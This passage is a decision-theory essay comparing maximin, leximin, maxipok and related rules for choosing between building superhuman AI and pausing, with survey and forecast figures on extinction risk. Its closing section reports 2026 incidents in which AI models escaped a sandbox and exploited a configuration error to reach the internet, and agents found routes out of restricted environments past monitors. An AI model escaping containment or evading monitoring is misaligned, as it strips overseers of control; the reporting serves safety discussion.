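In one of the paper's examples, two outfits have equally bad worst features, so maximin ranks the outfits as equal. The rule cancels those features and compares the remaining ones, but since nobody has ranked these, it leaves the outfits unranked.

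When the causes of extinction are unranked, no outcomes cancel in the original example of building and pausing. Each option could lead to an extinction that is not known to be better than any outcome of the other, so there is no verdict. In the first row of the table above, two extinctions by pandemic (P) cancel, leaving A and F for building and S and S for pausing. Pausing wins because stagnation (S) is better than extinction by AI (A). In the second row, only one extinction cancels, and the rule cannot compare A with P.

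These are the same results as unanimity gave. If an option passes the test in step 2, its worst remaining outcome is better than its rival's however we fill in the missing comparisons, so leximin selects it. If it fails, it has a remaining outcome that isn't known to be better than any of its rival's. Some way of completing the ranking puts that outcome below all of the rival's, and leximin then selects the rival. The two methods can differ only if the chooser has further reasons to rule out some completions.

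The table compares these two methods with a single band for all extinctions:

| Case | One band for extinction | Unanimity or partial ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Original example, causes unranked | Building | No verdict |
| Original example, pausing's extinctions certainly less bad | Building | Pausing |
| Pandemic kills despite aligned AI, and kills first | Pausing | Pausing |
| Pandemic kills despite aligned AI, but a misaligned AI kills first | Pausing | No verdict |

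Admitting that nobody can rank the causes of extinction is more honest than drawing a boundary, but it makes leximin less safe. Suppose someone proposes to end humanity deliberately and painlessly, and the chooser can't rank this extinction against one caused by AI. On some admissible rankings the painless extinction is less bad, so leximin ranks the proposal above building AI, and requiring all rankings to agree can't rule it out. If a painless extinction is certainly less bad, leximin ranks the proposal above building on every admissible ranking. If all extinctions instead fall in a single band and count as equally bad, leximin ranks building higher, because it leads to extinction in only two of the four states and the proposal does so in all four. Anyone who wants leximin to protect humanity's survival therefore has good reason to accept the band, along with the judgment about gaps needed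 to defend it.

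## Breaking the tie by the probability of catastrophe

If all extinctions are equally bad, leximin ranks building and pausing by the number of states in which each leads to extinction, and that number can change if the states are listed differently. Someone willing to use probabilities can break the tie more naturally by choosing the option that makes extinction less likely.

Bostrom proposed a rule like this in 2002 and called it maxipok. An outcome is "okay" if it avoids existential catastrophe, and under maxipok the best option is the one that makes an okay outcome most probable. He contrasted the rule with maximin, which he rejected because no option removes all existential risk. Maxipok compares the chances of catastrophe, so a vacuum phase transition that is equally likely under every option doesn't affect the choice.

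When Bostrom restated maxipok in 2013, he justified it by how much extinction would destroy. He estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live over the next billion years even if humanity never left Earth, so reducing the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save a hundred million lives in expectation. He called maxipok a rule of thumb and allowed that there are other moral goals. Maxipok is a shortcut for maximizing expected value, so it works only if catastrophe is that much worse than everything else, a premise leximin doesn't need.

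### What maxipok compares

Suppose each state s has a probability P(s), and let C be the set of outcomes that count as existential catastrophes. The probability that option a ends in catastrophe is

p(a) = the sum of P(s) over all states s in which a leads to an outcome in C.

Maxipok ranks a above b if p(a) is less than p(b), and ranks them equally if the two probabilities are the same.

The result depends on what belongs in C. Bostrom includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the technological capabilities it could have had. If the stagnation in the four-state example is permanent, pausing ends in catastrophe in every state, and maxipok selects building unless alignment is certain to be hard. If people could still resume development later, stagnation isn't a catastrophe, and the choice under maxipok depends only on the chances of extinction.

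Bostrom also defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth rather than the biological species. A future in which machines replaced people might not count as extinction in his sense, though it would still be a catastrophe if it had little value. The comparison with leximin is easiest if C contains only the extinction of human beings.

### From counting states to adding probabilities

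If there are n equally probable states, the probability of extinction is the number of extinction states divided by n. Leximin first favors the option with the fewest extinction states, so it minimizes the probability of extinction. If options have the same probability of extinction, maxipok doesn't choose between them, but leximin goes on to compare their next-worst outcomes.

A more general rule, upward lexicographic dominance, continues in the same way but doesn't require equal probabilities. Number the levels of outcome from 1, the worst, upwards, and let pⱼ(a) be the probability that option a leads to level j. Option a ranks above option b if there is a level k such that

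pₖ(a) < pₖ(b), and pⱼ(a) = pⱼ(b) for every j < k.

This rule is equivalent to leximin when all states are equally probable. If they aren't, it still agrees with maximin whenever the options' worst outcomes differ, because an option that cannot lead to extinction has zero probability of it.

In the four-state example, the first step selects building if the hazard is more probable than hard alignment, and pausing if it is less probable. Splitting a state, which reversed leximin's ranking, has no effect here because the copies divide the state's probability among them.

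When the probabilities of extinction are equal, the next-worst outcome decides. Suppose the next-worst is permanent tyranny:

| | Extinction | Permanent tyranny | Stagnation | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 10% | 3% | 0% | 87% |
| Pausing | 10% | 4% | 86% | 0% |

Upward lexicographic dominance selects building because tyranny is less likely than under pausing. If people could later leave the stagnation, maxipok also selects building, since the total probability of catastrophe is 13 per cent for building and 14 per cent for pausing. If we then lower the probability of extinction under pausing to 9.9 per cent and raise that of stagnation to match, maxipok still selects building, because it treats extinction and tyranny alike and their combined probability is 13 per cent for building and 13.9 per cent for pausing. Upward lexicographic dominance switches to pausing, because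 it compares the probabilities of extinction first, and even a difference of 0.1 percentage points settles the choice.

This sensitivity resembles the problem that Harsanyi raised with his example of a flight to a better job in Chicago. Upward lexicographic dominance improves on maximin because it would permit the flight if flying were no more dangerous than staying at home. But it would still rule out taking the better job if flying increased the risk of death even slightly.

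### A fifty-year pause

Suppose building superhuman AI now carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, while a pause exposes humanity to other dangers that carry a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction each year. The chance of surviving fifty years of pause is 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90.5 per cent, so the risk of extinction is about 9.5 per cent. If nobody ever builds superhuman AI and the other dangers end after fifty years, the risk of extinction is about half a percentage point lower with a pause.

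Suppose that people do build it after fifty years, and that safety research has reduced the risk to 5 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving both the pause and the launch is 0.905 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. The total risk is about 14 per cent, so the tie-break favours building now.

| Plan | Risk during the pause | Risk from building | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | None | 10% | 10% |
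| Pause for fifty years and never build | 9.5% | None | 9.5% |
| Pause for fifty years, then build | 9.5% | 5%, if humanity survives the pause | 14% |

The reversal comes from combining a state risk, which people face in every year of the pause, with a transition risk, which they face once, when they build. The figures of 0.2 per cent and 10 per cent cannot be compared directly, because the first is a yearly risk that accumulates. At 0.2 per cent a year, the total risk reaches 18 per cent after a century and 63 per cent after five centuries. A permanent pause at any constant yearly risk would almost certainly lead to extinction. If the yearly risk instead halved every fifty years, the total would never exceed about 18 per cent.

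A pause that ends in building only pays off if it reduces the transition risk by enough to make up for the years of exposure. The table shows how low the risk from building would have to fall, starting from 10 per cent:

| Length of pause | If other dangers are 0.2% a year | If other dangers are 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Below 8.2% | Below 9.1% |
| 20 years | Below 6.3% | Below 8.2% |
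| 30 years | Below 4.4% | Below 7.3% |
| 50 years | Below 0.5% | Below 5.4% |

Halving the yearly danger reverses the result for the fifty-year pause. If building afterwards carries a 5 per cent risk, the total risk is now 9.6 per cent, less than the 10 per cent from building immediately.

These calculations assume that a successful AI removes the other dangers. If it doesn't, people who build now also face those dangers for fifty years. At 0.2 per cent a year, their total risk over that period is 18.6 per cent, and pausing before building again has the lower risk, at 14 per cent.

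Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair. A rocket can stand on its launch pad for a long time, or drift through space for even longer, but it can't stay in midair for long. Using just enough fuel to hover would only delay a crash. The comparison is a good argument against a permanent pause if the yearly danger stays high. It doesn't show that humanity should hurry, though, because people can do safety research during a pause, while a rocket can't be repaired in midair.

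### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The 10 per cent in the example matches the median answer in the latest large survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group that has run such surveys since 2016, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

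The researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. The spread is more informative than either. Hanania gives the 25th percentile as 1 per cent and the 75th as 25 per cent in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

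The median has doubled since the 2023 survey, for which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent from 1,321 answers to the same question. In the same paper, people at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on a similar question before the event began, probably in part because people who were already worried were more likely to come. AI researchers who answer a survey about the future of AI may also differ from those who ignore it, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented.

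Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how AI Impacts framed its 2023 survey question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Either way, the question combines extinction with disempowerment, so it doesn't measure the probability of extinction alone, which is required to break the leximin tie if extinction is the worst outcome. The question also sets no deadline.

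The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, avoids these two problems but asks about a smaller disaster. Its panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Between May and June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of people within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

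| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The rapid scenario more closely resembles the option of building. But the probabilities given for these scenarios are of losing a tenth of humanity, so the probabilities of extinction must be lower.

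There is less evidence about other causes. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the same panel puts the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15 per cent by 2100, and attributes about two thirds of that to AI. That leaves roughly 5 per cent for all other causes, or about 0.07 per cent a year. This is only a rough guide, since the difference between two medians need not be any expert's estimate.

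Older forecasts point the same way. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes a four-month tournament in 2022 in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made and discussed predictions. The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 4 per cent for nuclear weapons, about 2 per cent for AI, 1.8 per cent for natural and engineered diseases together, and 0.05 per cent for other natural events. The experts on AI gave 12 per cent for AI.

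Bostrom cites two earlier figures for the risk of extinction itself. In an informal poll in 2008, experts on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government study of the economics of climate change, used a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or 9.5 per cent over a century. The Review assumed this figure in order to calculate a discount rate and did not measure the danger.

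The 0.2 per cent a year in the example therefore looks too high. Recent forecasts put the yearly chance of a non-AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity at less than half that, and most such disasters would leave survivors. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.02 per cent. A fifty-year pause then carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction from those causes, and pausing before building is better than building now if it reduces the risk from AI from 10 per cent to less than 9.1 per cent. On these numbers, the case for pausing is much stronger than in the example, provided that safety research makes even modest progress and the pause doesn't create new dangers.

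However, none of the surveys measures the risk if development continues on its current course. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. A low estimate from such a person partly reflects an expectation that humanity will pause, so it shouldn't count as evidence that pausing is unnecessary.

### Whether anyone can know these probabilities

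The most direct objection is that nobody has any basis for these numbers. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton said a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims. A forecast of extinction fails this test because nobody would be left to confirm it.

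Bostrom replies that the relevant probability is roughly how confident an ideally reasonable observer would be, given the evidence available now, rather than a measured frequency. In his example, if you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you to enter, even if it turns out to be empty. This definition clarifies what the probability means but doesn't provide a way to estimate it, and two careful people could reasonably reach very different levels of confidence from the same evidence about AI.

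Bostrom also gives a reason to distrust very low estimates. Suppose the estimated risk of some disaster is one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the risk is actually 5 per cent. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, almost all of it from the possible mistake. This reason for distrust applies to dangers during a pause as much as to dangers from AI.

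A better reply is that, in the four-state example, the first step needs very little information. The state where alignment is hard and the hazard comes leads to extinction under both options, so it adds equally to each option's probability of catastrophe. A chooser only has to judge whether "alignment is hard and no hazard comes" is more probable than "alignment is easy and the hazard comes". Many people who would refuse to give percentages could make that judgment. But someone under complete ignorance couldn't, so the reply has to deny that our ignorance is complete.

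That seems right about the present situation, since people know something about AI systems, pandemics and nuclear weapons. It is less clear that they know which policy makes extinction less likely. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls this the main problem with the rule. Slowing AI down might reduce the risk, but so might pressing on in the hope of solving alignment before someone less careful builds a misaligned system. If we can't tell which, the advice to minimize the risk doesn't help us choose.

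### When the probabilities are ranges

Someone might give a range for the probability of catastrophe instead of a single number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to narrow such a range by bringing together 22 people who disagreed. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

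If building carries a risk between 0.12 and 20 per cent, and a fifty-year pause carries one between 5 and 9.5 per cent, either option could be safer. A chooser who accepts only verdicts that hold for every probability in the ranges gets no answer. A cautious chooser could compare the upper ends and select pausing, but this applies maximin again, to probabilities instead of outcomes. If both ranges topped out at 20 per cent, the options would tie and the chooser would need another tie-breaker. Under complete ignorance, both ranges run from 0 to 100 per cent, which restores the original tie.

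Two options can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges of risk overlap, because the same unknown quantity may affect both. Suppose a ten-year pause would halve the risk from AI, and that other dangers carry a risk of 0.2 per cent a year. Pausing before building is then safer than building now if the present risk from AI is above 3.9 per cent. Someone sure that this risk is between 5 and 25 per cent could therefore choose the pause, even though the total risks of the two plans overlap, but someone who thought it might be as low as 1 per cent could not. Researchers can't agree on the level of the risk, but they may find it easier to agree on whether it is above such a threshold.

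### Whether surviving futures differ much in value

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, who wrote *Beyond Existential Risk*, accept that probabilities are available but deny that people should use them only to avoid catastrophe. They divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the subscript x for the action and b for a baseline. The gain in expected value is

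(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

An option can raise expected value by making catastrophe less likely or by making the surviving futures better. Maxipok considers only the first. In one example, a world government removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but makes the future 5 per cent worse. If the original future is worth 100, removing the risk adds 1 to expected value and making the future worse subtracts 5. Maxipok recommends the world government although it reduces expected value by 4.

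Maxipok would be safe to follow if surviving futures hardly differed in value. MacAskill and Assadi call this idea Dichotomy. It holds that almost all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that we can't produce one in between. Bostrom himself has written that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously from bad to good.

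One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out. Another argument is that value has a low ceiling, which most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. They reply that badness seems to have no corresponding limit, so bad futures could still differ greatly in value. A third argument is that the best use of resources is so much better than all others that only futures devoted to it matter. They are undecided about this, but point out that different groups might divide the resources of space. If only some groups used theirs in the best way, the total value could lie anywhere between the extremes.

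A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against Maxipok* draws the opposite conclusion from this last point. If a vast number of groups divided up space, their differences would average out and most surviving futures would have about the same total value, so the priority would be to survive until the division. This is a good reply if the groups are numerous and their values are largely independent, but it fails if a few companies or governments control the first superhuman AI and pass their values on to everyone else, which is what worries many people about building it.

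Maxipok could also be right if the effects of everything except a catastrophe eventually faded, as even long-lived empires have. MacAskill and Assadi think this century may be different. An AI that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly and check each copy against the original, so the institutions it protected might never change. MacAskill and Assadi think such a lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction.

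Another commenter on the forum objects that maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be false. The commenter says we should ask how often it gives good advice compared with other simple rules, which a few failures don't settle. This is a fair defence of maxipok as a rule of thumb, though the commenter adds that Bostrom sometimes seems to support a stronger version. But even as a rule of thumb, maxipok is least reliable when the difference in risk is small, as it is in the fifty-year example. There, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of survival if it builds now and an 86 per cent chance if it pauses first. If the pause made the surviving futures about 5 per cent better, by giving people time to decide how to share power and what rights to give digital minds, it would have the higher expected value despite the greater risk. If it left behind an authoritarian government, the surviving futures would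 be worse and the chance of survival would still be lower.

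## Whether leximin stays consistent when a pause can be ended later

A pause could be temporary. People could halt development, use the time to find out whether alignment is hard, and build only if it turns out to be easy. This plan requires a second decision about whether to build, and the people who make it might no longer want to follow the plan.

A decision rule is dynamically consistent if a plan that ranks best at the start still ranks best when the chooser reaches its later steps. The usual way to find such a plan is backward induction, in which the chooser solves the last decision first, takes that answer as given when solving the one before it, and works back to the present.

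### A pause that ends if alignment proves easy

The merit of the staged plan depends on whether the hazard would strike during the pause or only later. As before, 0 is extinction, 1 is stagnation and 2 is flourishing.

| | Hard, hazard | Hard, no hazard | Easy, hazard | Easy, no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building now | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pausing for good | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Staged plan, slow hazard | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
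| Staged plan, fast hazard | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the hazard is slow and alignment is easy, people build an aligned AI in time to avert the hazard. If alignment is hard, they keep pausing and survive only if no hazard comes. The staged plan then dominates both building now and pausing for good, so every rule that satisfies admissibility selects it. Maximin still ranks all three options equally because each could end in extinction.

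If the hazard is fast, it kills everyone before they can build. The plan's outcomes, from worst to best, are (0, 0, 1, 2), and those of building now are (0, 0, 2, 2). Leximin selects building now because its third-worst outcome is better.

The chooser may not know how fast the hazard is. If we list a fast hazard and a slow one as separate states, there are six states, and building now and the staged plan each lead to extinction in three of them. Leximin again selects building now, because the plan's next-worst outcome is stagnation. If we also list two kinds of alignment failure, building now leads to extinction in six of nine states and the plan in five, so leximin selects the plan.

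The plan also assumes that people can tell whether alignment is easy. Suppose the hazard is slow, but one of two kinds of alignment failure passes every test, so people build and go extinct. The plan still dominates building now, but it no longer dominates pausing for good, which avoids extinction if the failure is undetectable and no hazard comes. Leximin still ranks the plan above pausing for good, because both lead to extinction in three of six states and the plan leads to flourishing in two of the others. If there is a second undetectable kind of failure, the plan leads to extinction in five of eight states, while pausing for good does so in four, so leximin selects pausing for good.

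### Whether leximin carries the plan out

Suppose people adopt the staged plan, expecting a slow hazard, and then learn that alignment is hard, which leaves only two states. Continuing the pause gives (0, 1) and building gives (0, 0), so leximin selects continuing, as the plan does. If they instead learn that alignment is easy, building gives (2, 2) and continuing gives (0, 1), so leximin selects building, which also matches the plan.

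Maximin does worse. At the start it ranks pausing for good as highly as any other plan, so a chooser who follows it could adopt that plan. But if alignment proves easy, maximin ranks building above continuing the pause, 2 against 0, and the chooser has to abandon the plan.

Leximin stays consistent in every problem with a fixed, finite list of states, because it satisfies separability. If two plans differ only in what people do after a certain piece of news, and leximin ranks the first plan higher when we consider only the states that the news leaves open, then it also ranks the first plan higher when we consider all the states.

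1. For each level of outcome, count the open states in which each plan does better than that level. The first plan has the higher count at the lowest level where the counts differ.
2. Now add the other states. The plans have the same outcome in each of these, so both counts rise by the same amount at every level.
3. The counts therefore still differ first at the same level and in the same direction, so the first plan also ranks higher as a whole.

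Improving one branch of a plan therefore always improves the whole plan, so a best plan cannot contain an inferior later step. Ben Amor and colleagues use the same argument for their lexicographic rules, which compare paths through a sequence of decisions instead of states.

The result holds only if the ranking of outcomes and the list of states stay the same and the news does nothing but rule out states. It doesn't guarantee that the same people will stay in charge. Bostrom worries that a moratorium could become permanent through a succession of leaders, even if each is consistent, and this worry applies even if they all follow leximin.

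### Set-based leximin and backward induction

Set-based leximin lacks this kind of consistency. It ranks {0, 1} above {0}, but if we add a branch worth 1 to both, each set becomes {0, 1} and the two rank equally.

Adding a branch worth 2 to both options reverses the preference between them in the staged plan, as it did in the earlier discussion of axioms. Suppose the hazard is slow and people decide in advance what to do after the pause. If they build only when alignment is easy, the possible outcomes are {0, 1, 2}. If they build whatever they learn, the outcomes are {0, 2}. Set-based leximin ranks the second policy higher. But once people learn that alignment is hard, it ranks continuing the pause, with {0, 1}, above building, with {0}. Set-based leximin therefore recommends against building the deadly AI it had recommended planning to build.

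Backward induction doesn't help here. Using it, we correctly predict that people will keep pausing if alignment is hard, which gives the staged plan the outcome set {0, 1, 2}. Set-based leximin ranks building now, with {0, 2}, above the staged plan, even though the staged plan is at least as good in every state.

Weak monotonicity is the property that makes backward induction work. If one option ranks at least as high as another, it must still do so after we combine each with the same third option. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez, 2012) reports that expected utility has this property, as does a generalization of maximin that accounts for how plausible outcomes are. Some rules that add up payoffs using degrees of plausibility lack it, and the paper proves that finding the best plan under these rules is NP-hard, so no known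 method can do it quickly for every large problem.

Set-based leximin lacks weak monotonicity, as the reversal shows. Leximin has it, and more, since a strict preference stays strict.

### Giang's theorem on valuing branches

Expected utility makes backward induction especially simple because the chooser can replace each branch with a single number, its expected utility. Giang (2012) points out in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* that planners rely on this to break large problems into parts.

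Under leximin, the chooser can't replace the list of possible outcomes from continuing the pause with a single certain outcome. Continuing after learning that alignment is hard gives (0, 1). Any certain outcome worth more than 0 ranks above this because its worst case is better, and a certain 0 ranks below it. No certain outcome is equally good, so the chooser has to keep the whole list.

The chooser has to record how many states a branch contains, even when they all have the same outcome. Suppose some news would leave three states open and other news would leave one. One plan leads to extinction in the three-state branch and stagnation in the one-state branch, and another plan does the reverse. Leximin ranks the second plan higher, but the plans would tie if each branch were reduced to a single entry. If the scale is finite, the chooser can instead use the expected-utility form of leximin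 and record the sum of each branch's scores, though that sum may not match the score of any actual outcome.

Giang asks which rules under complete ignorance do allow the replacement. He treats ignorance as a state of belief that people can update, and assumes that someone who starts out completely ignorant and learns that some states are impossible remains completely ignorant about the rest. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and each option receives a value that must meet five conditions:

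- A certain outcome is worth itself.
- Only the best and worst outcomes matter.
- Improving either of these never lowers the value.
- Small changes in the outcomes don't make the value jump.
- Valuing each branch first, and then the set of resulting values, gives the same answer as valuing the whole option at once. Giang calls this sequential consistency.

He proves that any rule meeting all five conditions values options using a fixed number a between 0 and 1. An option is worth its best outcome if all its outcomes are at most a, its worst outcome if they are all at least a, and a otherwise. The rule is maximin when a is 0 and maximin's optimistic counterpart, which values each option by its best outcome, when a is 1.

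The Hurwicz criterion violates sequential consistency unless it gives all the weight to either the best or the worst outcome. With equal weights, it values an option with possible outcomes 0 and 1 at 0.5. Suppose the chooser expects news that will leave either only states worth 0, or some worth 0 and others worth 1. The first branch is worth 0 and the second 0.5, so applying the criterion to these two values gives the option a value of 0.25, half of what it was worth without the expected news.

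Part of the proof is short enough to give here. Let a be the value of {0, 1}.

1. Split the states so that one branch contains only 0 and the other contains both 0 and 1. The branches are worth 0 and a, so {0, a} must be worth a.
2. Split them so that one branch contains only 1 and the other contains both. By the same reasoning, {a, 1} must be worth a.
3. If an option's worst outcome is below a and its best is above a, it is at least as good as {0, a} and at most as good as {a, 1}. It must therefore be worth a.

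The table applies these rules to the four-state example with a slow hazard, taking extinction as 0, stagnation as 0.4 and flourishing as 1.

| | Building now | Pausing for good | Staged plan | Deliberately destroying humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 (maximin) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| a = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| a = 1 (best outcome only) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

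Any a above 0 is enough to reject the destruction of humanity. But the staged plan and building now could each end in either extinction or flourishing, so no choice of a ranks the staged plan higher, even though it dominates building now.

The theorem doesn't show that leximin is dynamically inconsistent. Leximin violates continuity and takes intermediate outcomes into account, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, whether or not it is sequentially consistent. The theorem does show that a continuous rule of this kind can distinguish very little. Giang writes partly for people who program artificial agents, who find single values very convenient. But for a choice about extinction, it seems better to keep longer lists than to ignore an additional state in which humanity survives.

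### The drowning effect in decision trees

Ben Amor and colleagues study worst-case rules for sequences of decisions. They represent a problem as a tree that branches wherever the chooser acts or an uncertain event is resolved. Each branch from an uncertain event has a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, which indicates only how plausible it is compared with the others. A path through several of these branches is as plausible as its least plausible branch. If they all have a possibility of 1, the chooser is completely ignorant, and the paper's basic pessimistic rule becomes maximin.

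In their example, someone who is rich but unknown runs a startup and chooses twice between saving money and advertising. Two plans begin with advertising and differ only in what the owner does if they are still rich and unknown afterwards. Under one plan the owner then saves, which could leave them poor, with a utility of 0.3. Under the other they advertise again, which never leads to a utility below 0.5. The basic rule still gives both plans 0.5, because the poor outcome is too implausible to lower the score. Ben Amor and colleagues call this the drowning effect, in which some outcomes hide differences among the others. The tie between building and pausing under maximin is an example, because extinction hides the differences among all the other outcomes.

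Applying a lexicographic rule only at the end doesn't fully solve the problem. Planners often simplify a tree by recording how plausible each final outcome is and forgetting the path. Suppose one choice makes a good outcome fully plausible, with a possibility of 1, and another makes it only 0.5. If reaching that choice has a possibility of only 0.4, both figures drop to 0.4, and the difference between the choices disappears. Ben Amor and colleagues therefore compare complete paths. Their algorithm uses backward induction but keeps a table for each branch:

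1. Each end of the tree starts as a table with one row, which contains its utility.
2. Where nature decides, the algorithm stacks the tables of the branches, adds a column for how plausible each branch is, and sorts the entries within each row and then the rows.
3. Where the chooser decides, it compares the tables row by row from the top and keeps the best one.

A tree with seven decisions in a row and two branches at every point has 5,461 places where the chooser might have to decide, and 2¹²⁷ possible plans, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Each plan has only 128 paths. The algorithm took just over three seconds at most to solve such trees.

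The drowning effect was common in tests on randomly generated trees. At most 82 per cent of the plans that were best under the basic rules were also best under the lexicographic ones, and the share fell as the trees grew longer. In a more compact model, where different histories can lead to the same situation, the share was never more than 60 per cent. The utilities in these tests came from ten levels chosen at random. If every plan could end in extinction, ties would be much more common, so the problem is probably worse for choices like building or pausing.

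In the compact model, the full method's running time grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so Ben Amor and colleagues also tried keeping only the first rows of each table. With 100 rows, at least 70 per cent of the resulting plans were still best under the full rule. This shortcut would be risky for choices about extinction, because if every plan had more than 100 paths to extinction, a pessimistic chooser would keep only identical rows and the drowning effect would return.

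Counting paths instead of states can also make leximin choose a dominated option. Consider a tree for the staged plan with a slow hazard. Building now needs only two paths, hard and easy, because the hazard makes no difference to it. The plan needs three, because if alignment is hard, the outcome is either extinction or stagnation, depending on the hazard. When the numbers of paths differ, Ben Amor and colleagues compare only as many rows as the shorter table has, unless those rows tie. Under complete ignorance, building now has (0, 2) and the plan begins with (0, 1), so building now wins even though the plan dominates it. To prevent this, whoever draws the tree must include the same states under every option.

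A pause that people renew every year has no last decision from which to work backwards. *Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2018) handles such problems by comparing policies over a chosen number of steps. That number can change which option leximin selects. Suppose there are two kinds of alignment failure, and the hazard could strike in any year, with each year counted as a separate state. Leximin selects pausing if the chooser looks one year ahead, but building if they look two or more years ahead, because each extra year adds more extinction states to pausing than to building.

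### When new possibilities turn up midway

The proof that leximin is consistent assumes a fixed list of states, but people who spend years studying alignment will think of possibilities that were not on that list.

Suppose building takes many years and people can stop at any time. With the original four states, leximin selects building, so they begin. Researchers then distinguish two kinds of alignment failure, and leximin selects pausing. When they distinguish two kinds of hazard, it selects building again. When they distinguish a third kind of alignment failure, it selects pausing again. Nobody has learned that anything is more or less likely, yet humanity has started and stopped twice, perhaps leaving half-finished and dangerous systems each time.

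A defender of leximin could say that changing your mind when you learn something is not inconsistent. This is a good reply if the discovery is a real surprise, such as a danger that nobody had imagined. It is less convincing when people merely divide a danger they already knew about, and they can often predict such divisions. Someone who expects alignment researchers to describe more kinds of failure over the next five years already knows which way leximin's count will move, but leximin gives them no way to take this into account now.

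Merging states that no available option distinguishes would stop these reversals but cause others. In the earlier example of a limited AI with an off switch, this approach selected pausing when the limited AI was an option and building when it was not. If the limited AI became impossible halfway through a pause, people would have to start building under this approach, even though they had learned nothing about alignment or the hazard.

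The staged plan is more robust if the hazard is slow, because it then dominates the alternatives however the states are split. Adding a new state could change that. For example, if people realized midway that a long pause might provoke a war that killed everyone, the plan would no longer dominate building now.

### How AI companies paused and restarted in 2026

Several pauses in 2026 resembled the staged plan in form. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the company said its aim was to ensure the technology's safety.

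OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. On 28 September, the company proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which models learn from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a thorough evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on a framework.

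Training resumed three days later. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. Before restarting, OpenAI fixed these flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but did not claim that escape had become impossible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

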